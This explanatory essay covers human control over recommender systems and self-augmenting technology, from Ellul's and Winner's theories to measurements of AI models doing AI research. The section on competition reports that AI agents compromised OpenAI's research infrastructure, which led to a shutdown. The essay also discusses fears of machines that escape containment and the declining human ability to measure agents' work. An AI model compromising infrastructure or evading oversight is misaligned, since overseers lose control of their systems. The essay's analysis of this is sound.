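# Human Control in Networks of Machine Learning and Recommender Systems

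## What control and agency mean, and how a recommender system works

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for each user, usually by predicting how the user will respond. They pick the next video on YouTube and TikTok, order the posts on Facebook and X, and suggest products on Amazon. Recommender systems learn from the behavior of the billions of people who use them. They have become a test case for whether people control the technical systems they build, an older question in the philosophy of technology.

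Two competing theses describe how technical systems that grow from their own results affect human agency. The removal thesis holds that these systems take agency away from people. Each result provides the means for another or creates a need for it, and people end up adapting to the system. The French sociologist Jacques Ellul called this kind of growth self-augmentation. The distribution thesis holds that these systems spread agency over a network of people, firms and machines in which no single agent controls the whole. On this view, users, engineers, advertisers and software produce the outcome together, so the machine has not taken agency away from people.

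Suppose a video feed fills up with angry political clips, though nobody at the company asked for them. A defender of the removal thesis sees a system that runs by itself while staff and audience react to it. A defender of the distribution thesis sees millions of clicks, thousands of creators chasing views and a scoring formula written by a team of engineers. Both descriptions can fit the same facts. But a person can contribute to an outcome without being able to steer it, and neither description settles who, if anyone, could have changed what the feed showed and kept it that way.

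### From a click to the next list

In ordinary programming, a person writes the rules. In machine learning, a person chooses a task, a set of examples and a measure of error, and a program adjusts the numbers inside a model until its predictions on the examples are nearly right. Nobody writes the resulting rules, and often nobody can work them out from the numbers. People still choose the task and the examples, and they decide what to do with the predictions.

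Thorburn, Bengani and Stray (2022), in *How Platform Recommenders Work*, reconstructed the usual design from company posts, papers by platform employees, journalism and leaked documents. Automated moderation first removes items that break the platform's rules, or marks them to be ranked lower. When a user opens the app, a fast, rough filter narrows perhaps millions of items to about 500 candidates that might suit that user. Some platforms mostly use posts from accounts the user follows, while others pick candidates with a smaller version of the main model that needs less computation.

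For each candidate post, the main model then estimates how likely the user is to like it, comment on it or share it, and how long they will look at it. *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), an essay by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan for the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes these predictions as based on how similar users responded to similar posts. Past behaviour matters most in judging similarity because there is so much of it. Someone who watches TikTok for an hour a day over four years and skips half the videos leaves a record of their responses to more than half a million videos. Even so, the predictions are poor for any one person. Users engage with less than 1% of recommended posts on most platforms, and with a little over 5% on TikTok. Narayanan argues that these systems are powerful in the aggregate, where they are good at finding videos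 that very many people, or a particular niche, will watch.

A list needs an order, so the predictions have to become one number. Engineers multiply each predicted response by a weight and add up the results. The sum is the ranking objective, the weighted score that they build the system to maximise. Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, reproduces a simplified version from Thorburn and colleagues:

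Value = 1 × P(like) + 3 × P(comment) + 10 × P(share) + 4 × (expected viewing time) − 6 × P(fake account) − 7 × P(low-quality news) − 10 × P(clickbait)

P stands for probability, and viewing time is counted in minutes. In a made-up example, two videos are each expected to hold the viewer for half a minute. A cooking lesson has a 20% chance of a like, 2% of a comment and 1% of a share, so it scores 0.20 + 0.06 + 0.10 + 2.00 = 2.36. A political rant has a 10% chance of a like, 10% of a comment, 8% of a share and a 5% chance of being clickbait. It scores 0.10 + 0.30 + 0.80 + 2.00 − 0.50 = 2.70 and goes first. If an engineer cuts the weight on sharing from 10 to 3, the lesson's score drops to 2.29 and the rant's to 2.14, so the lesson goes first even though the users and the model's predictions are the same.

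According to Thorburn and colleagues, some companies regularly adjust the weights as priorities change, and some fit them to each user. Others choose a single overriding measure, such as retention (the share of users who keep coming back), and let an algorithm search for the weights that raise it most.

A final pass spreads out items that are too alike, and the app shows the top of the list. It then logs what the user taps and skips, and how long they spend. Engineers retrain the model on these logs and the cycle repeats, so the model learns partly from behaviour that its own earlier lists prompted. This is a feedback loop, a cycle in which a system's outputs change the data it learns from next.

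X, formerly Twitter, published the code for its main feed on 20 January 2026, as the trade site PPC Land reported in *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). The company's own description of the code, updated in May (X, 2026), matches the process described above. Candidate posts come from accounts the user follows and from a search over all other posts. A model predicts fifteen responses to each post, from likes and replies to blocks and reports, and a weighted sum combines these predictions, with negative weights for blocking, muting and reporting. X has dropped its hand-written rules about which content is relevant and relies on the model instead. The description gives the form of the sum but not the values of the weights, so readers can't tell how much each response counts.

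Some newer systems merge the stages. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, built OneRec, a single model that generates recommendations directly. *A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (2025) puts its running cost at 10.6% of the staged system's, which gives other companies a reason to copy it. Kuaishou tested OneRec on feeds with 400 million daily users, and the *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) compares two versions with the staged system. The plain model increased the time people spent in the company's two apps by only 0.01% and 0.06%. Adding a reward model, a second model that scores the first one's suggestions, raised the gains to 0.54% and 1.24%. Someone still has to decide what the reward model rewards, so merging the stages doesn't remove the need to choose an objective.

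### Influence, control and veto

A party has influence over an outcome if the outcome would differ had the party acted differently. Even a user who watches one clip to the end has influence, because this changes the log and, very slightly, the next model. Control is the ability to bring an outcome to a chosen target and correct it when it strays. A veto is the ability to stop or refuse something without being able to direct it. For example, a viewer can switch off a television programme but has no say in its content.

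In *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (2019) distinguishes causation from control by comparing ballistic trajectories with remote control. A gunner causes a shell to land where it does but cannot correct for a gust of wind after firing, whereas a drone operator can correct for wind throughout the flight.

Control requires a target, a measurement and a means of correction strong enough to reach the target. Pearson's *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*, a chapter from an engineering textbook, begins with the standard example, a household thermostat. The resident sets a temperature, and a sensor measures the room. The thermostat opens the furnace's gas valve when the reading falls a little below the setting and closes it when the reading rises a little above. It needs both the setting and the reading to determine whether the room is too cold.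 If the furnace is too weak for the coldest night, the thermostat can still detect that the room is too cold but cannot correct it.

The same chapter shows how much measurement helps, using the example of a car with cruise control set to 65 miles an hour. If the controller ignores the speedometer, a 1% slope slows the car by 5 miles an hour. With the speedometer connected and the chapter's assumed settings, the car slows by only about a twentieth of a mile an hour.

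Measurement can also fail while the readings look normal. A thermostat near a fire keeps the living room at 68°F and leaves the person in the study cold. The Pearson chapter also retells a story about a new worker at a nitroglycerin factory who was told to keep a thermometer reading below 300 degrees, and who held the thermometer under the cold tap while the batch overheated.

This difficulty is severe in recommender systems because their sensors register behaviour. Brown lists several possible reasons why a user stopped at a video for twelve seconds. The user may enjoy such videos and want more. The video may merely have caught the user's eye, and the user may think it a waste of time. The user may have watched it out of hatred, or not watched it at all because a spouse had started talking. A company that raises viewing time to its target has controlled viewing time, but it cannot tell from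 the log alone whether it has given people what they want.

Agency is the capacity to act, and theories differ on whether it requires intentions or only making a difference. *Respect for Human Autonomy in Recommender Systems* (Varshney, 2020) uses the stricter definition, taken from medical ethics, in which agency is a capacity for intentional action and autonomy requires both agency and liberty, meaning independence from controlling influences. On this definition, agency and control can each exist without the other. A bus passenger can intentionally ring the bell and get off without steering the bus, while a thermostat controls a room's temperature without intending anything. Evidence that people have lost control of a system is therefore not enough to establish the removal thesis, because they may still act within it. Similarly, when defenders of the distribution thesis count the many agents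 in a network, they do not measure how much control any of them has.

These words do not always have these meanings. In *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022) use "control" for a user's power to choose what the recommender shows, and "agency" for control over the rest of the user's life, such as finding a job. They also warn that feeling in control is different from having control. Settings that do nothing can make users more satisfied, and users may not notice large effects from settings that work.

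### An invented video feed

Suppose a company runs a feed of short videos. Users watch, skip, like and report videos. Creators upload them, and advertisers buy places between them. Ranking engineers train a model to predict users' responses, and they adjust the weights. Executives set the yearly goal, such as total hours watched, and approve large changes. A regulator can demand documents, impose fines and forbid certain practices.

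| Party | Can influence | Can steer | Can veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | What the model learns, through every view and skip | Their own lists, in part, by following accounts and choosing topics | Single creators, by blocking them; the whole app, by leaving |
| Creators | The stock of videos, and what other creators imitate | What goes into their own videos | The use of their own work, by taking it down |
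| Advertisers | Revenue, and through it the executives' priorities | Their own adverts and, roughly, who sees them | Their own spending |
| Ranking engineers | Nearly everything the feed shows | Measured totals such as hours watched, by changing weights and testing the result | Updates that fail their tests |
| Executives | The same, through staff and budgets | The goal itself, and through the engineers the ranking objective | Any launch, and the feed as a whole |
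| Regulator | Company policy, through the threat of fines | Little, beyond legal limits that it can check | Practices that break the law |
| The model | The order of every list | Its own prediction error, towards a target that engineers set | Nothing, though a low score keeps a video out of sight |

Every row of the table lists some influence, but none amounts to control of the whole system. The executives can increase hours watched, but they cannot decide what creators will film next month or how a teenager will interpret it. Narayanan holds that a platform has "almost complete control" over what it recommends, but that engineers have very little control over the effects of their algorithms. These claims are consistent because choosing what to recommend is different from controlling the effects. In 2018 Facebook began ranking posts by predicted "meaningful social interactions", a weighted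 sum of likes, comments and similar responses, with the stated aim of showing people more from friends and family. Engineers controlled the score, but divisive content gained reach, and in 2019 Facebook found that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation and other harmful material.

Machine learning has also left engineers with fewer settings. Facebook's 2010 formula used weights that staff set by hand for each type of item, so they could rank photos above text. Its successor learned such preferences for each user from data. Even a powerful setting can give engineers little control. Narayanan simulated a platform that makes one post less visible in a network where users share posts. Lowering the chance of seeing the post by 10% hardly changed its reach, while lowering it by 20% cut its reach tenfold. An engineer could use this setting to change the post's reach enormously,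 but would struggle to achieve a chosen audience size.

The executives and engineers have more control than the other parties in the table, because only they together have a target, a measurement and a means of correction for the feed as a whole. Stray and colleagues describe the industry's usual process. A team chooses a metric, changes the ranking, tests the change on a small group of users and compares the results. If one figure rises and another falls, departments negotiate. The team may then set a numerical limit on how far later changes can push the first figure back down, and it keeps monitoring the results. The people who define the metrics have considerable influence over what the system ends up doing, so Stray and colleagues suggest that outsiders should help choose them. YouTube once ranked videos by the chance of a click, and sexualised and misleading thumbnails spread. Users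 could complain, but only the company could change the ranking score, which it did around 2012 by switching to expected viewing time.

*Human self-determination within algorithmic sociotechnical systems* (2019) proposes a measure called the barrier-to-exit, which is roughly the effort a user must make before the system recognises that their preferences have changed. When the barrier is high, a user can influence the list with every tap and still be unable to redirect it. Creators are more exposed, since an algorithm change that devalues one type of content could end a creator's business overnight. Nobody controls the whole of the invented feed, but this is compatible with one party having almost complete control over the ranking objective.

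### Four meanings of controlling technology

The definition of control used so far comes from engineering, but people who worry about technology have often meant something else. *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem* (Elkus, 2019) sorts the main meanings. The oldest that Elkus discusses comes from Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Wiener considered games in which all legal moves are knowable, a clear criterion scores them, and the player can adjust its moves to score higher. Under those conditions a machine can learn to beat its designer, and it will pursue the criterion as written, whatever the designer intended. For example, if executives choose hours watched as the criterion, a recommender will pursue hours watched even if they wanted something else. The remedy is to specify the target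 better and anticipate what could go wrong.

A second school asks whose target it is. From the late 1960s, critics argued that designers serve some people and overlook others. Elkus gives the example of a teenager with an old laptop and no money for security software, whom intruders spy on through her camera. The designers of security software may never have meant to neglect her, but computer security developed around armies and large organisations, and its products suit them. On this view, control means that the people a technology affects have a say in its design. The political theorist Langdon Winner objected that a technology's origins may explain little about its consequences. Elkus illustrates the objection with the well-known story that the New York planner Robert Moses had overpasses built low to keep buses full of poor people away from the beaches. Later research discredited the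 story, but whatever effect the bridges had did not depend on Moses's motive.

The third meaning is the fear that machines will overpower people, which Elkus traces to Wiener, Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good. Elkus sees more than a grain of truth in this fear, but criticises writers who assume an adversary that can adapt without limit and escape every container. Elkus argues that this assumption rules out any possible defence and that the resulting debates drift into the occult. This is a fair criticism of a style of argument, but it gives no evidence either way about how a particular machine will behave when somebody tries to correct it.

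Elkus finds the darkest meaning in Winner's book *Autonomous Technology*. People adopt a technology to improve their lives, arrange their affairs around it and lose the ability to do without it. This can happen without a hostile machine or a scheming owner. In Elkus's military example, armed forces buy information technology to become more flexible and decentralised, but generals then use the video link to command corporals. Fighting speeds up until analysts say the only answer is to hand still more decisions to machines. In the invented feed, creators would film what the score rewards, and advertisers would plan their budgets around the feed's audience. The executives could still veto the feed as a whole, but doing so would become more disruptive every year.

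## Self-augmentation: technical systems that grow from their own results

When creators film what a feed rewards, the feed has more to show, and a bigger feed attracts more creators. Jacques Ellul built a general theory of this kind of growth in *The Technological Society* (1954, English translation 1964). The book is about technique, Ellul's term for all the methods, in any area of life, that people have worked out by reason and that have "absolute efficiency" for their stage of development. Technique includes machines, but also assembly lines, filing systems, advertising campaigns and athletes' training plans. In *Technique and Control*, a book on Ellul's sociology, Elwell (2026) distinguishes physical technologies, ways of organising people, and the habit of looking for the most efficient means to a goal. Each supports the others. For example, the printing press needed new organisations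 to produce and distribute books.

Ellul held that technical progress within a given civilisation is irreversible and geometric, meaning that it multiplies at each step (2, 4, 8, 16) instead of adding the same amount (2, 4, 6, 8). He expected this because one discovery helps several fields and more techniques allow more combinations. The problems that techniques cause also add to this growth. In Elwell's example, the car advanced mass production, materials science and logistics, but it also brought pollution and traffic jams, which required further techniques.

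In Ellul's account, progress comes mostly from anonymous people in every trade who look for small improvements. Their accumulated improvements matter more than the inventor who finally combines them. Ellul concluded that technique now advances almost without decisive human intervention. This conclusion depends heavily on the word "decisive". If a thousand mechanics each make an engine slightly better, no single mechanic is decisive, because the engine would be nearly the same without that person's work, but it would not have improved at all if none of them had worked on it. Each mechanic influences the engine a little, but none controls how it develops.

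The mechanism therefore describes dispersed contribution but does not by itself show a loss of control, so a defender of the distribution thesis could accept all of it. A loss would also require that somebody had control earlier, and it is hard to say who controlled the development of the plough or the watermill. Ellul reached the stronger conclusion by also claiming that technique is autonomous. His later book *The Technological System* discusses autonomy and self-augmentation in separate chapters.

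At least three processes count as self-augmentation. People combine existing techniques into new ones, learning systems gather data from their own use, and AI systems do AI research.

### Combining existing techniques

When people combine techniques to make a new one, they can use it in later combinations. A stock of n techniques contains n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, so doubling the stock from ten to twenty roughly quadruples the number of pairs, from 45 to 190. If people tried every pair and a fixed share worked, the stock would grow even faster than Ellul's geometric progression.

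Most pairs of techniques are useless, and testing one takes time and money. A laboratory with the staff for fifty trials a year will run fifty trials whether it has 190 pairs to choose from or 19,000. If one trial in ten succeeds, it gains five techniques every year, which is an arithmetic progression. For progress to be geometric, the staff and budget for trials must also grow, or each trial must become cheaper or more likely to succeed. Better tools do sometimes make trials cheaper, so Ellul's claim of geometric progress can hold for a time in a particular field, but it does not follow from the number of combinations alone.

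People decide which combinations to try and who pays for them. Elwell observes that Ellul plays down the role of companies and governments, and gives the computer as a case where that role was large. Allied armies in the Second World War needed ballistic calculations for artillery, which led to ENIAC, an early electronic computer. Engineers later combined computers with communication lines because the US Department of Defense wanted, and paid for, a network connecting universities and defence contractors. The internet grew out of that network.

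Ellul's claim that technical growth is irreversible is also less strict than it sounds. Governments banned lead in petrol, and airlines retired Concorde in 2003 without a supersonic replacement. Ellul's defenders can answer that the total stock of technique did not shrink, because refiners replaced the lead with other additives and engineers still know how to build a supersonic airliner. But in defending the claim about the total, they concede that people can abandon a particular technique, and most political arguments about technology concern particular techniques.

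### Learning systems that gather data by being used

A recommender system feeds on the data it helps produce. As people watch videos, the log grows and the model's predictions improve, which may keep people watching longer. This requires no new invention. Elwell uses feed algorithms to illustrate the autonomy of technique, describing them as optimising themselves once created, and mentions in the same passage their "programmed goal" of maximising clicks or time spent. The model adjusts itself towards that goal, but people set the goal and can change it.

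This loop has limits that Ellul's general account leaves out. Users have limited time. The log records responses only to videos that the system showed, so it contains little information about what users would have thought of the rest. More data of the same kind also helps less and less. Suppose a platform wants to estimate the share of viewers who will like a video, and the true figure is 1%. The typical error is about 0.1 percentage points with 10,000 views and about 0.01 with a million, so the platform needs a hundred times as much data to make the estimate ten times as precise. Tastes may change while it collects that data.

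The loop also improves only part of the system. Retraining on new logs changes the prediction model's parameters but leaves the app's design and the ranking objective as they were. At Kuaishou, it was engineers who decided to merge the recommender's stages and add a reward model. Staff also decide what the app logs, when to retrain and whether to launch the retrained model. Users supply the data and can withhold it by leaving.

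### AI that does AI research

In the newest process, companies use their AI models to write code, run experiments and monitor the training of later models. Much of this work goes to agents, models that carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as a code editor. If each model does this work better than the one before, progress could speed up without more researchers. Researchers call the full version of this process, in which an AI system builds its own successor, recursive self-improvement.

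Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, both published measurements in 2026. Anthropic gave two figures on code in the filings for its initial public offering. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) reported the first from the October filing, and a Chinese news report, 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), gives both from the amended November filing. Anthropic also estimated how much research Claude leads, in a September post on measuring the pace of AI development. OpenAI published *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) in September and *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) in November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the November estimates and their caveats.

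| Company and period | Figure | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Over 90% | Share of contributions to the company's codebase that Claude wrote |
| Anthropic, July to September 2026 | Over 45 times | Code contributed per engineer per day, compared with the daily average for 2024 |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | 26%, up from under 1% in February | Share of AI research and development work that Claude led under human supervision, as rated by Anthropic's own models |
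| OpenAI, mid-August 2026 | 3.1 | Eight-hour days of agent running time for each day of human work in the research organisation |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | 46%, up from 23% in March | Estimated share of tasks that agents finished without human intervention, for tasks that would take a person two to four hours |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | 35%, up from 13% in March | The same, for tasks of four to eight hours |
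| OpenAI, 1 August to 18 October 2026 | 79% and 25% | Estimated success without human intervention at monitoring training runs, and at writing the code that runs and serves models |

These figures measure different things, and only some of them bear on control. The 90% figure measures who wrote the code. A programmer who works in a modern language still decides what the software does, even though a compiler translates the program into machine code. Engineers at Anthropic now spend more time directing and reviewing and less time writing line by line. The 26% figure matters more for the removal thesis because "led" comes closer to steering, and it rose steeply within six months. But the ratings came from models made by the company that published the estimate, and people supervised the work.

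Much faster coding can speed up research only modestly, because coding is only part of the work. Suppose coding takes up 40% of a project and becomes 45 times faster while everything else stays the same. The project then takes 0.60 + 0.40/45, or about 0.61, of its former time, so it is roughly 1.6 times as fast. Even instant coding would make it only 1.67 times as fast. Anthropic's own assessment is in this range. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports from the company's August risk report that AI made its research significantly faster, though the company did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the main bottlenecks. It also lists computing power as a limit that may matter more as the others ease.

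OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents between March and October, so the doubling in success rates may not reflect greater ability alone. In the September report, an AI classifier judged whether agents had succeeded, and OpenAI left out cases where the outcome was uncertain. Over the preceding six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. Running time measures input, since an agent can run for hours and produce nothing useful.

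People mostly keep the tasks that require judgement. Very little of the text that OpenAI's agents produced was high-level planning. People at the company set research priorities, choose which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) quotes the company as calling humans "still central to AI development".

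It is uncertain how long this will last. Anthropic tested whether Claude could choose the next step in real research sessions better than the human researcher had. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* gives a score of 51% for November 2025 and 64% for April 2026. BeInCrypto's *Anthropic Admits AI Is Learning to Build Better AI Faster Than Expected* adds that the sessions came from just before the researcher took a wrong turn. That favours the model, because the human choice in each case had turned out badly. The improvement from one model to the next is still informative, since both had the same advantage. Anthropic also cautioned that Claude had not yet shown the taste to choose which problems matter most.

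Outside evidence points to a similar limit. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and companies have focused their training. It warns that progress on tasks without such checks may not have sped up as much. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* describes a set of case studies in which agents worked on research software. They rewrote a genetics tool so that its main computing step ran 98.6 times faster, but across the case studies they could not reliably judge whether their work was scientifically correct.

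Control also requires measurement, and people may be becoming less able to measure these systems even where they keep the final decision. An engineer who could read a day's code in one hour in 2024 would need 45 hours at the present rate of production. Engineers therefore have to rely on tests, samples and summaries, often from other models. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a November report from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". A manager can veto a model's release without knowing enough about the model to correct it.

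### Competition and investment

The political scientist Allan Dafoe argued in *On Technological Determinism* (2015) that economic and military competition pushes societies towards particular technologies. This differs from the view that technique grows by its own momentum, which implies that its growth should not depend much on rivalry or budgets. If one kingdom adopts cannon and its neighbour refuses, the neighbour must eventually copy the cannon or risk conquest. A historian later sees cannon everywhere, and the result looks inevitable although every ruler made a choice. Dafoe calls this military-economic adaptationism. The explanation works best on a large scale and over long periods. Within one workshop or one decade, preferences and accidents have more influence, and historians who study invention closely tend to find them.

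What it would take to stop the growth depends on whether competition or inner momentum drives it. If competition does, a company that stops alone will lose business to others, but an agreement that binds all of them could slow the whole field. AI companies describe their situation as a competitive one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as making recursive self-improvement the core of the business plan and as claiming that the company will lose to its rivals without it. On the same reading, Anthropic will slow the frontier only as part of an industry-wide arrangement. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* also reports the company's view that the world would benefit from being able to slow or pause such work so that society and safety research can keep up.

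OpenAI published its September figures the same weekend that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, issued a warning, calling for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). Dafoe's mechanism predicts that people will say they want a slower pace and keep going. Their statements are weak evidence by themselves, since "our rivals would do it anyway" is also convenient to tell investors and regulators. An enforceable agreement would be a better test, but the companies have not yet had to work under one.

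Deliberate investment also explains much of this growth. OpenAI announced in autumn 2025 that it aimed to have an automated research intern by September 2026. It said that month that it had reached the goal, and it has set March 2028 as the date for an automated AI researcher. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Customers help pay for such plans. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, estimate that OpenAI's annualized revenue rose from $13 billion to over $40 billion between August 2025 and August 2026. Development is concentrated in a few countries. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China and 5 from South Korea. A theory of pure combination could account for some of this concentration, because places with more techniques have more to combine,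 but it cannot account for companies' commitments to buy computing power or the target dates they publish.

The people who make these decisions are also identifiable and have voting rights. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the seven founders has 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, and a separate trust can elect a majority of the board. These arrangements determine who may order a stop, but not what would be lost by stopping.

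Managers at OpenAI did give such an order. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company temporarily shut down a service that it used for training. It also paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. On 7 August it further restricted work on its Astra model because early evidence suggested that the model might have critical cyberattack abilities. In the following week, the computing power that researchers used for Astra-class models in the training work under study fell by 59.2%, while the amount they used for other models rose by 17.2%. The increase offset about 85% of the drop, so total use hardly changed.

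The restriction did reduce Astra work, its target, so this case does not prove that the system gets around every obstacle, as Ellul's readers might conclude. The rest of the computing power stayed in use because researchers with valuable machines and unfinished projects found other things to run, and nobody had told them to leave the machines idle. OpenAI concluded that discussions about the pace of AI should also cover what companies do with the computing power that a restriction frees.

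Ellul can reply that his definition of technique includes organisation, so companies, armies and stock markets belong to the system, and competition between them is one of the ways it grows. This reply is consistent, but if every possible cause of growth counts as part of technique, no observation could show that something else was driving it. The narrower explanations are more useful because they can be tested. A binding agreement that left the pace unchanged would count against Dafoe, and steady progress after a collapse in funding would count against investment as the main cause.

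### Technological drift

Competition and investment don't explain changes that nobody intended. Winner (1977), in *Autonomous Technology*, calls this technological drift. People develop each technology with a narrow set of considerations in mind, and the technologies then interact in ways that no person or institution foresaw. People still control each tool when they use it, but this gives them no control over the combined effects, which societies have few means of regulating. Winner preferred "drift" to "determinism" because a drifting ship has no fixed destination. The competition Dafoe describes, by contrast, pushes technology towards whatever gives an advantage.

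On responsibility for side effects, Winner adds that planners may not intend them, but the original plan seldom contained anything to prevent them. An engineer who raises the weight on comments in a feed does not want more quarrels, but if no one on the team is assigned to count them, they can increase for a long time before anyone reacts.

OpenAI's September report contains a small example, although it doesn't use Winner's term. Several teams had held regular office hours to help researchers with failing experiments. During 2026 attendance fell as researchers took their questions to agents instead, and one team ended its sessions to work on other improvements. Posts in a main internal help channel also declined. Each researcher asked whoever answered fastest, and the report describes no plan to replace colleagues with agents as the source of help.

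By November the habit had become hard to break. In a hypothetical survey that EconoTimes describes, the median OpenAI researcher would have given up 30% of the team's computing power or 40% of its staff to keep the agents. Managers could still switch the agents off, but they would then need colleagues with the time and knowledge to answer the questions again. Fewer people get practice at answering them with each month that passes without office hours.

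## The argument that technical systems remove human agency

OpenAI's managers can still switch off the agents that their researchers have come to depend on. Defenders of the removal thesis have to show that dependence of this kind, spread over a whole society, leaves people unable to direct what they have built. Ellul and Winner supply most of the argument, which runs as follows:

- Efficiency settles which technique people choose.
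- Techniques require one another, so refusing one is costly.
- People adjust their goals to the means available.
- Nobody understands the whole system.
- Therefore people no longer direct it.

If the argument is sound, it undermines every part of control. People do not set the target if they let efficiency and the available means determine their goals. They cannot measure how far the system has strayed from the target without understanding the whole, and they cannot correct it if refusing a technique would leave them too much worse off. Ellul accepted this conclusion with few reservations. Winner is more cautious and judges whether technology is out of control only for one part of the argument at a time.

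### Efficiency and the choice of a measure

Ellul calls the rule of efficiency automatism. People calculate which available method gives the most for the least, and they take it. Heystee (2023), in *Jacques Ellul, AI, and the Autonomy of Technique*, likens this to working out that 4 is greater than 3. Once the calculation is done, nobody has anything left to decide. Someone may still pick a slower method out of habit or affection, but Ellul would not count that as a technical choice. People who choose less efficient methods also tend to lose, because efficient armies win more wars and efficient factories produce more goods.

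Ellul combined automatism, self-augmentation and the other traits of technique into a larger claim that he called autonomy. He held that technical progress shapes economics and politics, and that neither directs it from outside. He traced workers' move to the industrial cities to a technical problem, which was how to distribute and consume the goods that factories now made in such quantity. He thought this problem lay beneath the more obvious cause, the factory owners' wish for profit. *Confronting the Technological Society*, in The New Atlantis, gives automation as Ellul's clearest example. In his view, industry and the military adopted it because it had become possible, and the economic and political reasons came afterwards. Autonomy extends to morality, since people who judge a method only by how well it works see no need for any other standard.

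But *From Technological Autonomy to Technological Bluff* (Hanks and Hanks, 2015) defines efficiency as output "with respect to some goal", so nobody can calculate it without first choosing a goal. Suppose a hospital must choose between two scanners. One handles 30 patients a day and misses one tumour in ten, and the other handles 20 and misses one in fifty. The hospital cannot tell which is more efficient until it decides how much longer patients should wait so that doctors miss fewer tumours. Similarly, a ranking formula orders posts automatically, but only after an engineer has chosen the weights.

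Hanks and Hanks also mention products that failed, such as the Betamax video recorder and Apple's Newton. They therefore take Ellul to mean that people pursue and justify techniques in the name of efficiency, whether or not those techniques are efficient. This reading is easier to believe, but it leaves people with more than one option. For example, two ministers can defend opposite transport plans as efficient if one measures journey times and the other measures fuel use.

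### Techniques that require one another

A technology works only if people supply the conditions it needs. Winner calls this the technological imperative. A car, for example, is useless without factories, repair shops, fuel and roads. Similarly, hearts became scarce only after surgeons could transplant them.

The historian David Landes, whom Winner quotes, traces a longer chain of effects through the industrial revolution. Textile machines increased the demand for coal and steam engines. Engines and machines needed iron, and making iron took more coal. Moving all of this required railways and steamships, which used still more iron and fuel. Winner writes that "even the most clear-sighted choices may be blind ones." A mill owner who bought an early spinning machine, for example, was not thinking about railways.

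Hanks and Hanks compare the process to a ratchet. Once families live in separate houses far from shops, schools and work, a car makes far more sense than an underground railway. Every new suburb then strengthens the case for more roads.

Ellul concluded that people cannot accept the good techniques and reject the bad. His example, which Heystee repeats, is nuclear energy, where he thought research had to produce the bomb before it could produce the power station. But physicists ran a controlled chain reaction in Chicago in December 1942, more than two years before anyone exploded a bomb. The bomb came before the power station largely because governments at war wanted it first.

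People have also refused techniques and reversed them. Japan's rulers suppressed firearms while the country was isolated, because guns undermined the samurai and the feudal order. They resumed arms production in the nineteenth century, when foreign powers threatened Japan. Hanks and Hanks read the case as showing that a society can abandon a technique but tends to take it up again. Japan returned to guns because its rivals had them, not because its other techniques required them, so the case supports Dafoe's explanation from military competition better than it supports Ellul.

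American environmental law is harder to reconcile with the claim that technical systems remove human agency. Within about a decade of Rachel Carson's book *Silent Spring* (1962), the United States had created the Environmental Protection Agency and passed laws on clean air and clean water. Hanks and Hanks reply that Ellul never denied such victories. In his view, these victories take place inside a larger system that determines which changes are possible, and they often add to that system, as when power companies respond to acid rain by fitting scrubbers to their chimneys.

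The scrubbers do add to the stock of technique, but a government that sets an emissions limit, measures emissions and makes companies fit scrubbers until they meet the limit has exercised control in the ordinary engineering sense. The premise still holds in a weaker form, because refusing a technique becomes harder as people build more on top of it, and sometimes so hard that no one will do it.

### Goals that follow the means

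According to The New Atlantis, Ellul accepted that people often control particular techniques. They operate machines, build roads and print newspapers, but in doing so they adapt to what these techniques require. Winner developed this observation into a theory of reverse adaptation, "the adjustment of human ends to match the character of the available means".

Few people who deal with a large technical system go through the whole sequence in the usual view of tools, where a person wants something, picks a tool, uses it and judges the result by the original wish. Most meet the system only at the end, as consumers, and their general aims become wishes for particular devices. Someone who wants to get around comes to want a car, and someone who wants to talk to distant friends comes to want a telephone service. Each wish then becomes a reason to maintain the network behind the device.

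Measurement can change goals in the same way. In the 1970s American pupils spent much of their last school year practising for multiple-choice entrance tests that a computer could score. The tests could not assess writing, and Winner quotes an official of the testing organisation who said teachers feared that schools would stop valuing it. Ellul's defenders can therefore answer the objection that somebody must choose what to count by saying that people do choose, but they choose what their instruments can record. Engineers are in a similar position when they can log how long people watch but not whether they regret watching.

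Organisations also adjust other people's goals on purpose. Winner describes how they control their markets, influence the politicians who regulate them, look for new missions, create the needs they serve and announce crises that justify expansion. After the moon landings, NASA proposed a space shuttle, flights to the planets and colonies on asteroids. The underlying argument for each project was that the country should not break up such a capable team. American power companies spent millions advertising appliances that used a lot of electricity while warning the public of an energy crisis.

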